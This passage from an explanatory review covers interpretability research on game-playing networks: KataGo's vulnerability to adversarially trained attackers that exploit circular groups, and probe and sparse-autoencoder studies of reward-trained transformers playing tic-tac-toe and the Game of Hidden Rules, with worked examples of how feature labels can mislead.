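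Self-play can't be essential to the failure either. The convolutional network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* learned from a million human games, and the original attacker beat it in 70% of games that began with a loop. A network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers lost only 24%. Loops are rare in human games too, so a lack of examples could explain the failure in both kinds of training. The mixed network predicted the fate of the looped stones better, with a mean squared error of 1.07 compared with 2.58. But predicting "undecided" for every stone would give an error of about 1, so the mixed network was still far from judging loops reliably.

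### What ratings leave out

Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's rating at 4,500 when it searches 512 positions per move, compared with 3,845 for the top human player at the time. With that gap, the human would be expected to win about 2% of games against KataGo. The ratings can't show that a beginner-level program could win nearly all of its games against KataGo, because they predict results from a single number per player. They are also based mostly on games in which both sides play good moves, and such games rarely produce a circular group under threat.

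Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and it had played about 57 million training games, apparently without anyone learning to exploit circular groups. The attacker found a reliable method in about a million games. Training an attacker has an advantage over testing agents on simplified games, such as Pong with a motionless opponent, because nobody has to guess in advance which change will matter. Failing to find a weakness is much weaker evidence than finding one. The repaired versions of KataGo looked safe against old attackers until researchers trained new ones, so a fair test of a repair has to include a new search for failures.

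It is therefore uncertain whether KataGo still misjudges circular groups. Its training site announced a new and very strong large network in April 2026, but the latest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. Researchers still use KataGo to measure features of Go positions. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures the tension in a position from KataGo's ownership predictions, and reports that the results stay stable when KataGo searches between 20 and 200 positions. That check covers random variation in the search, but it would not detect a misjudged circular group, because KataGo can make that mistake at every one of those settings.

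## Small board and rule games: transformers trained by reward

KataGo's designers gave it some Go concepts as inputs. A language model can instead learn human concepts from descriptions of games in the text it is trained on before it receives any reward. Text about tic-tac-toe, for example, often mentions turns, blocks and winning lines. If a model has a feature for one of these after reward training, the feature may come from the text rather than from play. Researchers can check by running the same tests before and after reward training, or by studying a network that was never trained on human text.

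### Concepts learned from text

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, measured how much text alone can supply. They took transcripts of text adventures, in which a player opens chests and picks up keys, and trained probes to predict the state of each object. The networks learned only to predict text and received no reward. These are the results for a network called BART:

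| What the network learned from | Objects with every fact correct |
|---|---|
| General text, then game transcripts | 95.2% |
| General text only | 91.1% |
| Game transcripts only | 81.2% |
| Nothing (random weights) | 74.5% |

Most of the improvement over random weights came from general text.

Newer language models also represent hidden game variables without training on the game, but they use this information poorly. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) decoded information such as an opponent's secret poker card from the models with better than chance accuracy. Acting optimally on the decoded information would have improved the models' payoffs in about 95% of games.

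Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, trained general-purpose language models by reward on chess puzzles, and the models' accuracy levelled off at 25 to 30%. Before this training, none of the models could work out the board position after a few moves. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the models had been trained on too little chess text for reward to make up the difference. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, applied reward training to transformers first trained on human chess games. On hard puzzles, it brought out correct moves that the models had almost never chosen before, so reward can do more than strengthen existing habits.

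### How a sparse autoencoder works

Two studies from 2026 look for features in reward-trained transformers with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a list of activations, x, as a sum of a few directions from a much longer list. It first calculates a strength z for each feature, then rebuilds the activations from the features' directions d:

z = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

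Training adjusts W, b and the directions to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes having many features active. Some versions also add a constant to x̂ or limit the number of active features directly.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder has learned to calculate the features' strengths as max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − 2x₁) and max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2).

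| Position | Activations x | Feature strengths z | Rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can win on this move | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| My opponent threatens to win | (0, 2) | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| The game is over | (3, 4) | (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) |

Both neurons are active when the game is over, so neither has a single meaning, but each feature is active in only one kind of position. Strengths of (3, 4, 0) would also rebuild the last row exactly, but they add up to 7 instead of 5, so the penalty is lower for the single feature.

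Nothing in the training refers to threats or finished games, so a person has to look at where each feature is active and name it.

### Tic-tac-toe in words and in pictures

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained three small language models to play tic-tac-toe. The game has only 5,478 legal positions, so they could calculate the best moves in each. Their best model, Qwen2.5-1.5B (about 1.5 billion weights), reads a position, writes out some reasoning and gives a move as a number, from 1 to 9 for X and from 10 to 18 for O. The reward gives equal weight to choosing a best move, choosing a legal move and using the right format. The model receives this reward after every answer, so credit assignment is easy.

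The researchers described the board either in words, row by row ("Row 0: empty, O, X"), or as a picture made of text characters. The table shows how often the model chose a best move.

| | Board in words | Board as a text picture |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 8.0% | 12.2% |
| After reward training | 75.6% | 50.3% |

Boards shown as a picture were slightly easier for the model than boards in words before training and much harder afterward, so part of what it learned depends on how the board is written. Replacing X and O with random symbols mattered less, lowering the score for boards in words to 70.1%. In a separate run that kept some positions out of training, along with all their rotations and reflections, the model scored 71.9% on those positions and 72.9% on the ones it had trained on, so it had not simply memorised its training positions.

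### Concepts before and after reward training

Nagar and Tan trained their autoencoders on ordinary text so that the features would not just reflect tic-tac-toe data. They then ran tic-tac-toe positions through the model and the autoencoders at eleven layers and eight stages of training, and plotted the results on a two-dimensional map that places similar activations close together. For each concept, the F statistic compares the distance between groups of positions along the map's main axis with the spread within each group.

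They also trained probes on the model's activations, without an autoencoder or a map. The probe scores below are AUCs, for which random guessing gives 50%. All figures are for middle layers, before and after reward training.

| Concept | F on the map | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 → 316 | 100% → 100% |
| Early, middle or late in the game | 274 → 2,330 | 100% → 100% |
| Strategic situation | 82 → 194 | 68.6% → 68.4% |
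| Rotations and reflections of the same position | 26 → 12 | 70% → 70% |
| Line patterns | 11 → 39 | 86.1% → 85.6% |
| Whether the position is legal | – | 100% → 100% |

"Strategic situation" separates finished games into wins and draws, and unfinished games into types such as "guaranteed win" and "must block".

Reward training made none of these concepts easier to decode, but it changed how strongly some of them organised the map. In the middle layers, the stage of the game replaced the player's turn as the main division, though the turn became prominent again in later layers. The growing importance of the stage is less certain than its F value suggests, because the stage still explained about 20% of the variation along the largest direction in the raw activations, while the share explained by the turn fell from 15.1% to 6.2%.

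The perfect scores before reward training don't show that the model learned these concepts by reading about games. The stage of the game depends only on how many squares are filled, which the prompt shows, so a probe might decode it even from a network with random weights. Legality may be easy to decode for a similar reason, since many impossible positions have the wrong number of Xs and Os, as Nagar and Tan acknowledge. The model also played ordinary moves in impossible positions, although nobody had trained it to flag them.

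The low score for strategic situations is surprising because the model finds a best move three quarters of the time, but it is weak evidence that the trained model has no concept of a threat. The probes read activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes its reasoning, so they would miss a threat that it detects while writing. The label also records only that a threat exists and omits which square to block, which the model needs. By the first saved stage, the model had already learned to recognise finished games, with 97.8% accuracy.

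The model's play is consistent with the probe results on symmetry. Nagar and Tan compared its moves in rotated or reflected versions of the same position, using only positions with one best move. The model chose corresponding moves in 60.5% of these pairs, whereas a player that treated the versions as equivalent would do so every time.

### Line patterns and the chosen move

The map contained small clusters of positions that shared a pattern in one row, column or diagonal, such as a top row with one empty square. These clusters existed both before and after reward training. Impossible positions also appeared near legal ones with similar lines. Nagar and Tan conclude that the model improved by relying more on information visible in the prompt, not by forming new strategic concepts.

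They did not test whether the model uses line patterns to choose its moves. Even if it did, this would not necessarily be a shortcut, because a threat in tic-tac-toe is itself a line pattern made up of two marks by one player and an empty square.

The researchers took 100 pairs of similar positions with different best moves and copied a whole layer's activations from one position into the other, at the point where the model gives its answer. At layer 25 of 28, the model then played the best move for the copied position in 66 cases, compared with 12 when the activations came from an unrelated position. Copying at layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect. The activations may already contain the chosen move by layer 25, so this test shows where the decision is present but not which concepts led to it. The researchers also pushed activations along the direction for whose turn it was, but the model never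 switched between X's numbers and O's. A feature can therefore dominate a map of the activations without any sign that the model uses it to choose moves.

### A small network that infers a hidden rule

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer that was not trained on human text. The transformer plays the Game of Hidden Rules, which *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail. Nine pieces of various shapes and colours lie on a 6 × 6 board with a bucket at each corner. The player puts pieces into buckets, and the game accepts or rejects each move according to a rule that the player never sees. In Mathew and colleagues' experiments, the reward is 0 for an accepted move and −1 for a rejected one.

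Tan and colleagues used only two rules, and one of them applies throughout each game:

| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The network has six layers, with 256 activations for each token. Its input lists the pieces on the board and up to eight earlier moves with their results. It first learned to imitate successful moves from a script, and was then trained by reward for 10,000 games. By the end of the imitation stage, it matched the script's choice of bucket 57.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, so some of its knowledge of the rules may have come from imitation.

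The trained agent usually starts as if rule 2 applies. In one game under rule 1, it put a triangle in bucket 2 and the game rejected the move. It then put a triangle in bucket 3 and a star in bucket 1, both correct under rule 1. Its weights were fixed during these games, so it must have inferred the rule from the rejection in its input. A perfect player would average half a mistake per game, because it has to guess once. Tan and colleagues call their evidence for this strategy qualitative, since it consists of example games.

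### Features for shapes, buckets and strategies

The autoencoder for this agent has more than 8,700 features. For each shape and bucket, Tan and colleagues selected the features that were correct at least 80% of the times they were active. They counted a shape or bucket as detected whenever any of its selected features was active.

| Concept | Share of cases detected | Share of detections that were correct |
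|---|---|---|
| Shape of the chosen piece | 78.5% | 72.2% |
| Chosen bucket | 100% | 51.3% |

The bucket features together detected every case, but nearly half of their detections were wrong. This can happen even when each feature is fairly accurate. Suppose the agent chooses bucket 2 in 25 of 100 decisions, and each of 12 features is active in eight of those decisions and two others. Each feature is then right 80% of the time it is active. Together, the features could cover all 25 decisions, but if their mistakes never overlap, they also produce 24 false detections, so the group is right only 51% of the time.

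Bucket features are also unsurprising because, as in Sokoban, the agent's activations must contain its next move. Tan and colleagues made these features more likely by training the autoencoder to predict the agent's moves as well. The shape features are more informative because the agent selects a piece by its coordinates, not its shape. A useful control would be to look for features that track the chosen piece's colour, which the agent can see but neither rule uses.

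Some features seemed to correspond to strategies. One was active when the agent put a circle in bucket 1 at the start of a game, which worked about half the time, as expected for a first guess. Another was active when it put a square in bucket 2, which always worked. Tan and colleagues interpret the first feature as related to testing a rule and the second as related to acting on the right one. But an agent that tries rule 2 first puts a square in bucket 2 only after finding out that rule 1 applies, so a feature that represented only "square to bucket 2" would also be active only on successful moves.

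The researchers did not alter any feature to see whether the agent's moves changed. They could, for example, erase the square feature after a rejected move and check whether the agent still switched to rule 1, similar to how other researchers changed a Sokoban agent's plan.

### Labels chosen after seeing the features

Tan and colleagues tested shapes and buckets because the rules depend on them, but they described the strategy features after looking at the 64 decisions in which each was most active. A label chosen this way can fit by accident. Suppose a feature is active in only five of the sampled states, and an unrelated concept is present in half of all states. The concept has a 1 in 32 chance of being present in all five, so it would appear to match about 250 of 8,000 such features perfectly. If a researcher can choose from ten such concepts for each feature, the chance that at least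 one fits perfectly rises to 27%, but the chosen label would be right only half the time in new states.

Nagar and Tan's line patterns carry a similar risk, because a program searched small groups of positions for patterns that at least 70% of each group shared. These patterns could include squares labelled "taken", meaning occupied by either player. If ten positions each have one empty square in a random place, there is a 56% chance that at least seven have a full top row, and the top row is only one of eight lines the program could match.

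One way to test a feature's label is to look for cases that contradict it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that were more active in text with step-by-step reasoning. Depending on the model and data, 45 to 90% of these features also became active when the researchers inserted a few typical words into text without reasoning. In the Game of Hidden Rules, a similar test would use boards without squares. If the feature for putting squares in bucket 2 means "rule 1 applies", it should also be active when the agent handles triangles after a rejection.

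Another remedy is to choose features on one set of games and score them on another. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, did so for transformers that had learned from chess and Othello transcripts without reward. They selected features that reliably indicated a particular piece on a particular square in 1,000 games, then used them to reconstruct the board in 1,000 others. These are the best F1 scores:

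| Method | Chess | Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on a network with random weights | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on the trained network | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders missed some information that the probes could read, but their success clearly depended on what the networks had learned.

Looser tests can miss this difference. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) had a language model write explanations of features, then scored how well the explanations predicted where the features were active. Features from random networks often scored about as well as features from trained ones. Autoencoders that have learned little can also do well on such tests. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept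 parts of their autoencoders at or near random values, and these autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Games allow a stricter test because researchers can calculate the correct label for every position.
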